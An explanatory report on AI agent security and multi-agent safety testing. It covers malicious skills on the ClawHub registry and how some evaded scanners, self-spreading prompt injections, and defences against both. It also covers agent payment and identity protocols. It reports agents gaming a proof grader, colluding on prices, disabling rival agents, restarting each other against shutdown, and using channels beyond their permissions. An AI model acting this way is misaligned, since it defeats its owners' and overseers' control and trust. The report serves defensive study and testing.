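| 1 February | Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 (12%) |
| By 5 February | Antiy | At least 1,184 | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Snyk | 76 | 3,984 (2%) |
| Later update | Koi Security | Over 824 | Over 10,700 (8%) |
| 20 April | Zhao and colleagues | 627 | 66,157 (0.9%) |
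| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 (0.3%) |

The high estimates of the share of malicious skills come from the first weeks, when ClawHub was small and a few accounts flooded it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate of 17% from that period. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites about 20%, based on more than 800 malicious skills, which implies a registry of roughly 4,000. Koi Security's later update covered 10,700 skills, and a similar number of malicious ones made up only 8% of them.

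The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts. In April, two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Without those two publishers, the share of skills confirmed as malicious falls from 0.9% to 0.1%. One of them, hightower6eu, had already been identified as a source of more than 300 malicious skills when The Decoder reported on ClawHub's new scanning. The April count may therefore include skills that the registry had labelled as malicious but not yet removed.

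By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still on the registry, all with a warning label. ClawHub has become better at removing known malicious skills. The fall from 627 to 206 is weaker evidence of this, because one count relied on human reviewers and the other on an automated verdict. None of the figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

### What ClawHub's moderation does now

ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware-scanning service, in February. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the service compares a skill's digital fingerprint with its database and analyses the files if it finds no match. Koc and colleagues describe two further scanners. One looks for risky patterns in code and text, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. A language model then uses the results and information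 about the publisher to rate the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub blocks malicious skills and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

The scanners rarely agree. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. This makes sense because VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power, so neither would be enough alone.

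Some harmful skills still got past the checks. Unit 42 found five on ClawHub between February and May, and OpenClaw deleted them after the team reported them. One hid its malicious command in a file with 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners. Another gave financial advice and always recommended products through the publisher's own referral links. It downloaded the list of products each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice after users had installed the skill. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills on three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub.

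Stricter scanning would also flag more skills by innocent authors. In May, ClawHub rated 25,504 skills as suspicious, or 38% of the total. One was a TV remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer. Its description didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged as suspicious. The true number of errors is probably higher, since some authors won't have noticed the label or bothered to appeal.

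Malicious skills are now rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. In a test set where half the skills were malicious, about 80% of the flags from Zhao and colleagues' scanner were correct. On the real registry, the scanner flagged 2,473 skills, and reviewers confirmed only a quarter of them.

### Can hostile instructions spread between agents?

A planted instruction could also tell an agent to pass it on. If each infected agent infects more than one other on average, the instruction can spread through a whole network.

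Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with messages they had refined over many rounds to spread as well as possible. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an instruction could survive only in their files. The agents resembled OpenClaw's and had a file called SOUL.md, which the framework adds to every prompt and the agent can edit.

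Agents that had copied the message into SOUL.md infected 55% of the agents they met next, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. The message could keep spreading if each infected agent met two others at the higher rate, or about six at the lower rate. An owner can therefore slow the spread by making files like SOUL.md read-only for the agent.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agent's standing instructions worked even better. It stopped nearly all infections, even when the researchers refined their messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message. Agents with a task were also harder to infect than idle ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

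The same methods failed to spread in more realistic conditions, on a copy of the agent social network Moltbook, except for a version that used conventional malware to overwrite the file. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson accepts that this kind of spread is currently easy to limit but gives reasons for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They left one another messages in a shared software registry, and some justified continuing the attack by pointing out that other agents were doing it. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the tests and used models that refused fewer requests, and the agents that found the messages were probably already looking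 for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence about ordinary assistants. But it shows that agents can find channels nobody meant them to use. A warning about strange messages may also do little when the message helps an agent with its own task.

### What each defence stops and what it costs

Some defences make the model harder to fool, while others limit what happens once someone has fooled it.

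**Model training** is the easiest defense for an owner, because the provider does the work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes a model trained to find prompt injections that work. OpenAI then used that model's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. Training lowers *p* everywhere at once, but can't bring it to zero.

**Filters** check text before the agent reads it, or check tool calls before the framework runs them. If a filter removes 90% of the items that would have fooled the model, *p* falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the risk from 200 items falls from 63% to 9.5%. The benefit is smaller if the filter is a model similar to the agent's and misses the same attacks.

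**Separating the reader from the actor** limits what a successful attack can do. Nadia could have one model read her email with no tools and return only a sender and a list of proposed times. A second model, which never sees the email, uses those fields to update her calendar. A hostile email can still cause a wrong time, but it can't pass on a request for her files. The framework must enforce the format, because a free-text summary could include the hostile instruction. This design requires an extra model call and is less flexible. If Owen also asks Nadia to bring a document, the request is lost unless the format has a field for it.

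**Fixed data-flow rules** go further. The framework labels each piece of data with its source and sensitivity, and ordinary code decides where it may go. For example, a rule might block sending anything from Nadia's mailbox to an address outside her contacts. Such a rule works even if the model is completely fooled, and it can stop a leak made up of individually permitted steps. Zhao and colleagues' scanner uses similar labels to find dangerous skills before anyone installs them. But somebody has to write the rules, and they will sometimes block legitimate work, such as Nadia's first email to a new client.

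| Defence | What it stops best | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Familiar kinds of injection | New or repeated attacks | Little for the owner |
| Filters | Known patterns and obvious commands | Hostile text that looks like ordinary advice | False alarms and extra model calls |
| Separate reader and actor | New commands hidden in outside text | False information in the permitted fields | Less flexibility |
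| Fixed data-flow rules | Leaks to destinations the rules forbid | Harm within the rules, such as a misleading email to a contact | Set-up work and blocked tasks |
| Reviewed and signed skills | Known bad skills and altered copies | Content that a skill downloads later | Delay for authors and work for reviewers |
| Memory that records its sources | Outside text that later passes for the owner's wishes | Instructions that the agent saves in ordinary files | Extra storage and more questions for the owner |

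A signature proves who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a skill too. A signature also wouldn't have stopped the financial adviser from downloading new recommendations. In May, signing on ClawHub was still a proposal. Until registries review skills thoroughly, owners should install few, read every file and block network connections that the skill's description doesn't explain.

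Labels that record where an agent's information came from have to stay attached when the agent rewrites that information in its memory. If Nadia's agent reads a stranger's email and writes itself a note about it, the note should keep the label "from a stranger's email". Otherwise the agent will later treat the note as its own conclusion. Partial measures fell short when Das and colleagues compared defences on a subset of their cases. The harmful chain succeeded in 71% of runs with no defence and in 34% when another model audited new memories. Removing the memory tool cut the rate to 11% rather than zero, because agents saved their aims in ordinary files instead. The labels therefore need to cover every file the agent can write and later read.

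Nadia can get much of the protection without building any of this if her agent can only draft replies and has no web access or other way to send anything. A hostile email could still produce a bad draft, but she would see it before sending it.

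## Testing how agents behave as a group

A group of agents can fail safety tests even if each agent passes them on its own. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may also develop dangerous abilities that no single member has.

Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group. Suppose Nadia runs two agents. Each stops as soon as she tells it to, but each also has a sensible instruction to restart the other if it goes offline. Whichever agent she stops, the other restarts it. Each agent would pass a test of whether it obeys a stop command, but she can't switch off the pair by stopping them one at a time.

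Refusals can fail in a similar way when a harmful job is split among agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude subagents. The subagents carried out the tasks, although the model might have refused the whole campaign. Anderson says Anthropic's monitoring failed because the work was divided this way.

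*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on RedCode, a set of tests involving risky code. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with an orchestrator. In another benchmark, AgentLeak, auditors who read only a team's final output would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations. A group test therefore has to record the messages between agents as well as the final output.

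### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ but overlap, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This is broader than the everyday meaning of conflict, since it includes fishing a lake until it is empty. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

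Each failure needs its own kind of test:

| Failure | What to set up | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | One shared goal, with different information or habits | The group's result compared with that of one agent that knows everything | The group does much worse |
| Conflict | Goals that partly clash, with a compromise available | How often agents reach the compromise, how long they take and what damage they do first | Sabotage, an exhausted resource or no settlement |
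| Collusion | Rival agents, with and without a private channel | Prices or other results compared with those under real competition | Outsiders pay more, even if the agents' messages look innocent |

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures. A tester can vary most of them directly:

| Risk factor | Meaning | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
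| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Give a decisive fact to only one agent |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | Change who can message whom |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Reward agents for beating each other, then for the group's total |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Let the test run longer and the agents react faster |
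| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises | Add a binding agreement and see whether results improve |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities its members lack | Give the same task to each member alone |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | Replace one member with a hostile agent |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents can pursue clashing or harmful aims more effectively. An owner who switches to a better model should repeat the tests for conflict and collusion before any others.

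### When agents share a goal

To show that good drivers can fail together, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules and another on Indian conventions. Cars move right for an ambulance under the American rules and left under the Indian ones. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Some of the failures could come from the training itself and not from the clash of conventions. Testing a pair of models trained on the same country's rules would help separate these causes.

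In August 2026, Anthropic tested a less visible problem, in which the group has all the facts it needs but no single member does. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, and each agent knows a different one. Every agent sees three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, so A looks better to all of them. They have to pool what they know to find out that B has more strengths.

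In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed decisions about hiring, investment or property and then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so some of the groups did worse than chance even after a discussion.

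A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the decisions were easy. The groups failed because agents didn't mention facts that only they had, or because the others stuck with the apparent consensus. The owner of a team of agents can run the same test by choosing a decision that one agent gets right with all the facts, then dividing those facts among several agents.

Agents also need to detect unreliable reports from other agents. In another Anthropic experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

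These two tests should be run together because an instruction to distrust unusual reports might help an agent resist a liar, but it would also make the agent more likely to dismiss a colleague who has the decisive fact. A model has improved only if it does better on one test without doing worse on the other.

### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still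 ran into similar failures.

A simple measure of conformity is the chance that two agents picked at random made the same choice. If 18 of 30 agents choose the same name and the other 12 all choose different ones, 153 of the 435 possible pairs match, or 35%. Matching branch names cause only some confusion. If the agents are choosing a supplier or when to sell an asset, the same figure indicates how many of their owners would be exposed to one mistake. Correlated errors limit the value of a vote in much the same way.

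Anthropic's experiment with a job queue shows how a choice that makes sense for one agent can overload a shared system. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Asking more often improved an agent's chance of getting a slot, so the agents wrote programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One such program would need about 22 hours to send that many requests, but ten could send them in just over two.

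A test with a single agent would probably have missed this, because the system could cope with one agent that kept retrying. The tester has to add agents gradually and count the jobs the whole group completes. If that number falls as the group grows, the agents are interfering with each other. Owners could make each agent wait for a random time and double the wait after every refusal. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions.

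### When agents want different things

The standard test of conflict between agents uses a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, five agents can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, a fifth more, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take all the fish that are left.

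Hammond and colleagues report results from GovSim, which put 15 language models in charge of a lake, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because the tester can calculate the sustainable catch exactly.

In practice, conflict may come from instructions that clash by accident. In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same Python program, but gave each copy a different target language. At first, none of the copies had information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

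All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Sometimes one agent won by locking the others out, and sometimes the others gave up. In the best runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, agreed on a truce, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human.

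With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled, and dozens of conflicts with each were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% truce rate is misleading because Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic counted those runs as truces. A tester should record the worst thing that happened during a run as well as how it ended. If two of three agents lost access to a live system for an hour, its owner would hardly call the run a success, even if it ended in a truce.

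A truce can also go against the owner's wishes. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran the program best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. Someone who owns all three agents can overrule the result, but when the agents have different owners, each loser has given up its owner's goal without asking. A good test therefore checks whether the agents told a human before they settled.

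### When agents ought to compete

Anthropic tested collusion with a pricing game for three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers in such games go to the cheapest seller, so rivals should keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

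Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers in a competitive market also end up charging about the same. What matters is how high the price is:

collusion score = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

If competition would bring the price to €10 and a single seller would charge €20, agents that charge €16 score 0.6. A score near 0 would mean that the agents were competing, even if their prices matched closely.

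Collusion without messages also seems to happen outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28%. These algorithms were much simpler than language models, so agents don't need to discuss a price to keep it high.

Collusion between agents is hard to detect by reading their messages. Li and colleagues report that in Colosseum, a test of agents that are supposed to cooperate for everyone's benefit, a language model acting as judge could not reliably spot hidden coalitions. They needed measures of regret, the gap between the best available result and the one the agents achieved. Suppose the best schedule for a hospital scores 100 points, but the agents choose one that scores 90, and two of them gain while everyone else loses. That pattern is suspicious even if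 every message was polite and reasonable.

Statistical tests can detect collusion well when the tester knows what fair results look like. In ColludeBench, which covers pricing, auctions and peer review, a combination of these tests caught every colluding run among 600 runs, with no false alarms. This will be harder in a real market, where nobody knows the competitive price for certain.

### How false proofs spread through 100 agents

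In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set out to study how agents collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted.

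After 57 minutes, the group had solved 37 problems with valid proofs. Then one agent found a way to change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem without changing the theorem's text. This is like proving that 2 + 2 = 5 by first declaring that "5" means four. The text was still correct, so the grader accepted the proof. Other agents looked in the library for good techniques, found the false proofs and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get all 34 remaining problems accepted.

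| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Almost two-thirds of the agents that noticed the trick objected to it. They still lost, because a few cheating agents could finish the problems much faster than honest agents could prove them.

Every agent was told that the system would detect cheating and reject the work. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, some changed their minds about cheating after they saw false proofs pass and concluded that the threat was a bluff. Another reason was that each problem closed as soon as any agent submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents kept losing work they had nearly finished.

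The agents that objected did most of what a person might do, warning colleagues, posting in public, going on strike and sending the organisers reports that described the fault and how to fix it. But nobody was reading the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise a cheat. Even a person who checked the reports once an hour would have had only a 45% chance of looking during those 27 minutes. A test of this kind should therefore measure the time from the first violation to the first report, from that report to a human reading it, and from then until the cheating stops.

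It is unclear whether stopping the agents from communicating would be safer. Without the library, the other agents would have had to discover the trick for themselves. But The Next Web points out that the library also let honest agents see the false proofs, so there would have been fewer objections without it. Running the same problems with and without the library would show which effect is larger.

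### Incidents outside the planned experiments

Agents have cooperated in unplanned ways at least twice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs that were meant to be separate.

Clark describes a milder case from June. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers to a task. The task should have let them read the web but not write to it. Testers who look only at the channels they gave the agents would miss this kind of cooperation.

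Anderson warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and draws three other lessons from the recent incidents. One is that agents without any lasting bad goal can still go wrong together if the same situation affects them all in the same way. Showing that a model has no hidden long-term plan doesn't rule this out. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

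He also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than typical agents. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, because it needs help that an agent with a modest goal can usually do without. The argument is plausible but speculative, and the Hugging Face case doesn't support it well, because those agents' only goal was to get the answers to their test.

The third lesson is that training against one failure can cause another. Agents that learn to follow an orchestrator may also follow a rogue group, and those that learn to resist outside influence may become harder to correct. For example, Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, and in a simulated market Claude then lied, formed cartels and refused refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

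The evidence for these lessons is incomplete. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI's monitoring was switched off, and outside investigations were still underway when Anderson wrote in August.

There was also no sign that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the attack, whereas a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected to cheating. One likely reason is that OpenAI's honest agents had little chance of finding the hidden channel, while all of DeepMind's agents could see the library. This is a reason to give agents an open channel and read what they write there.

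### Do groups of identical models exaggerate the danger?

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with nearly the same instructions, often started at the same time. Real agents have different owners, memories and tasks, and many run on different models. Anthropic expects them to vary more in their behavior than its test groups did.

The objection is strongest for the experiments on conformity. Thirty agents with different histories would be unlikely to choose the same name for their code, and some might have found a gentler way to use the job queue. But variety among real-world agents is limited too, since thousands of owners may use the same model with the default settings of the same framework. A sudden event such as a price crash would reach all their agents at once.

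tbreak reports that DeepMind's agents all ran on the same model and differed mainly in the field of mathematics their instructions assigned them, yet they split into cheats, objectors and agents that noticed nothing. The same split appeared in separate runs. Copies of a model don't always act alike, and a group can fail even when most of its members behave well.

Testing with identical models could also make some dangers look smaller than they are. Two copies can predict each other's reasoning fairly well, which probably makes a truce easier to reach. Agents from competing companies might take longer to work out each other's goals. The driving experiment failed because the models were different.

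An owner can look for the cause of a group failure by running the same test three times, first with identical copies of an agent, then with copies that have different instructions and memories, and finally with agents built on different models. If the failure disappears when the instructions and memories differ, varying them may be enough to prevent it. If it remains even with different models, it probably comes from the rules or incentives of the situation.

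Newer models seem to behave better in groups. Mythos 5 did best at resisting a liar and pooling hidden facts, and it nearly always reached a truce. However, every other model did badly at pooling hidden facts, so that improvement was not gradual. Anthropic also warns that a more capable model can use force more quickly. The cartels in the simulated market show that a change in training can make behaviour worse from one version to the next, so a good result applies only to the version that produced it.

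### How much testing there is

Li and colleagues found 40 agent safety benchmarks published up to March 2026. Nine of them test groups of agents, all in a sandbox with a limited set of tools. None of the nine tests how one agent's failure spreads through a system in real use. Six measure only safety, so a team that refused to do anything could get a perfect score on them.

Developers publish even less. According to Anderson, the reports that accompany new models contain almost no tests of agent groups apart from the simulated market and some basic checks for Claude Opus 5.

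Testing single agents is a poor substitute for testing groups, and the results are inconsistent from one test to another. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than chance. If a model's score for resisting hostile text doesn't predict its score for refusing harmful tasks, there is little reason to expect either score to predict how the model behaves among other agents.

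An owner with a small team can still learn a lot from a trial on copies of the real systems. The owner could start all the agents at once, give one false information, give two others conflicting instructions, and see whether anyone receives a warning. Each trial should count as one result however many agents take part, because agents in the same group influence each other. Even if 30 trials all go well, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

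*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the stakes, based on expert opinion. It reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, an area in which 109 of them claimed expertise. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They saw one another's reasons between rounds.

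The average estimate was above 5% for every risk, even on the assumption that governments and companies take practical precautions. It was above 10% for only five risks. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate was between 5% and 10%.

That estimate is probably too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who choose to study a danger tend to worry about it more. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with good records do. The threshold also matters, since a financial crash could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. One expert saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, so the estimates overlap and can't be added together. The survey ended in November 2025, before millions of people started running OpenClaw and before the group experiments and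 incidents of 2026.

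## Setting rules for agents that belong to different owners

When a test exposes a fault in a group of agents, someone who owns all of them can fix it. If the agents have different owners, each owner needs rules they can check without trusting the others. The rules have to establish who owns each agent, what it may commit its owner to, how the parties record and pay for a deal, how others learn of bad conduct, and who can halt the system.

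Suppose Nadia wants a return flight to Lisbon. She allows her agent to spend up to €300 on a ticket, as long as it buys before Friday. Her agent passes the search to another company's booking agent, which deals with an airline's agent.

### How the agents make contact

A2A handles the conversation. Google released it in April 2025, and its maintainers finalised version 1.0 in March 2026. As Ghumare describes it, an exchange has six steps:

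1. Nadia's agent downloads the booking agent's card, which lists several ways to connect in order of preference, and uses the first one it supports.
2. Her agent logs in and sends a message with the dates and destination.
3. The booking agent either answers immediately or opens a task with its own ID.
4. If the booking agent needs to know about luggage, it changes the status to "input required". If it needs a permission it doesn't have, it changes the status to "authorisation required". Both pause the task.
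5. Nadia's agent follows the task by asking for its status, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the booking agent an address to send updates to.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the artifact contains a flight offer. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if Nadia changes her mind, her agent has to start a new one.

The booking agent goes through the same steps with the airline's agent, this time as the customer. Nadia's agent can track the task it gave the booking agent, but not the one the booking agent gave the airline's agent.

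Ghumare also writes that A2A has no standard registry where Nadia's agent could look for a booking agent, and that it leaves payment to other protocols.

### Whose agent is this?

An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, so that customers send their requests to the attacker. To prevent this, the company can sign its card with a private key. If anyone changes the card, the signature no longer matches. But as Ghumare notes, a signature proves only that the card is intact. Nadia's agent still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

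AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, provides evidence of which organisation published an agent. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a "badge", a signed credential that links an agent's card to its publisher. Anyone can verify a badge without a prior relationship with the publisher. However, organisations can issue identities to themselves, so how far a valid badge can be trusted depends on who issued it.

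Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows what can happen when identity checks fail. On 31 January 2026, three days after the site launched, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key in its public code that gave anyone full access to its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. It also held private messages, some containing keys to OpenAI accounts, and 35,000 email addresses. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, so a single edit to a popular post could have put a prompt injection in front of thousands of agents.

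The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple program, and people could post while posing as agents. Gal Nagli, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to tell people from agents.

Badges could have made it harder to impersonate a particular agent, provided the private keys weren't in the same database. They wouldn't have shown whether a person or a model wrote a post, because a signature identifies only the key used to sign it. That limitation matters on a site that promises conversations between agents, but much less to an airline, which needs to know who will pay, not whether Nadia typed the message herself.

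### What an agent may commit its owner to

Suppose the airline's agent needs Nadia's passport number. It pauses its task and requests the number from the booking agent, which pauses its own task and passes the request to Nadia's agent, which asks Nadia. Her answer should go directly to the airline over a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it.

A2A defines how to ask for permission, but AGNTCY points out that the protocol doesn't specify what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. One approval also doesn't necessarily cover later messages in the same task.

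AGNTCY's existing software enforces standing permissions, which let an agent use certain tools whatever task it is working on. Permissions that apply to a single task and end with it would be safer, but AGNTCY hasn't built them yet. A2A messages also have no field for the requested operation, so the receiving agent must work it out from ordinary text. This makes it hard to enforce a rule that lets a caller search for flights but not book them. AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow what a caller may do, because otherwise an agent could gain the right to book just by declaring it.

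An agent can also commit its owner to things that don't involve money. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and join Moltbook and other platforms. It created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and started screening dates. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) quotes Luo as saying the profile didn't show who he really was.

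Luo needed a rule, ideally enforced by the framework, that his agent must ask him before it opens an account or publishes anything in his name. MoltMatch could also have asked him to confirm the profile before anyone else saw it. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented the agent from posting the profile.

Confirmation wouldn't have helped June Chong, a Malaysian model whose photos appeared on one of the site's most popular profiles. She had no agent and didn't use dating apps. A digital innovation professor told AFP that someone had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her photos. If so, that person would have confirmed the profile. To protect her, the site would have had to check that the account holder was the woman in the photos.

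### How the parties record and pay for a deal

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets other companies check Nadia's €300 limit. Its main tool is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one exact purchase.

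AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can buy something while its owner is away. For Nadia's flight, the steps would be:

1. Her agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. A confirmation screen that doesn't use a language model shows the conditions, and she approves them with her fingerprint. This creates two open mandates, one for the trip and one that allows up to €300 until midnight on Thursday. Both name her agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
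2. The booking agent finds a ticket for €280. The airline signs this exact offer, and the booking agent passes it back to Nadia's agent.
3. Nadia's agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the flight or the price.
4. Her bank checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The airline checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the token. Both return signed receipts.

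| Who checks | What they check | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | The conditions on the confirmation screen | Her agent gets permission for the wrong trip |
| Nadia's agent | The booking agent's card and publisher | An impostor learns her plans and sends a fake offer |
| Booking agent | Whether the caller may see this task | A stranger who learns the task's ID reads or cancels her request |
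| Nadia's bank | The signatures, the agent's key, the amount and the deadline | A thief uses a copied permission, or the agent buys a €450 ticket |
| Airline | Whether the approved offer is the one it signed and meets Nadia's conditions | She pays for a flight on the wrong day |
| Payment processor | Whether the token belongs to this purchase | Her payment goes towards something else |

The bank, the airline and the processor must make these checks in ordinary code, even if they use a model to communicate, so a persuasive message can't raise Nadia's limit. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the bank and the processor, so the airline's sales agent doesn't need to see it. This doesn't keep the budget private if Nadia's agent tells the booking agent that she would pay €300.

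The booking agent can't complete the purchase itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so step 3 needs a signature from Nadia's agent. If Nadia's agent shared its private key with the booking agent instead, the booking agent could make any purchase the mandates allow, and the records would show that Nadia's agent had approved it.

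AGNTCY's planned permissions would become narrower each time one agent passed them to another, but somebody would still have to track total spending to protect a budget. If Nadia's agent hired two booking agents and gave each a limit of €300, neither limit would exceed hers, but together they could spend €600.

A single agent can overspend in the same way. If Nadia's agent used its open mandates with two airlines at once, it could buy one ticket for €280 and another for €290, each within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to comply. Nadia's bank could enforce the rule more reliably by recording which mandates her agent has already used.

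### Whether agents make good purchases

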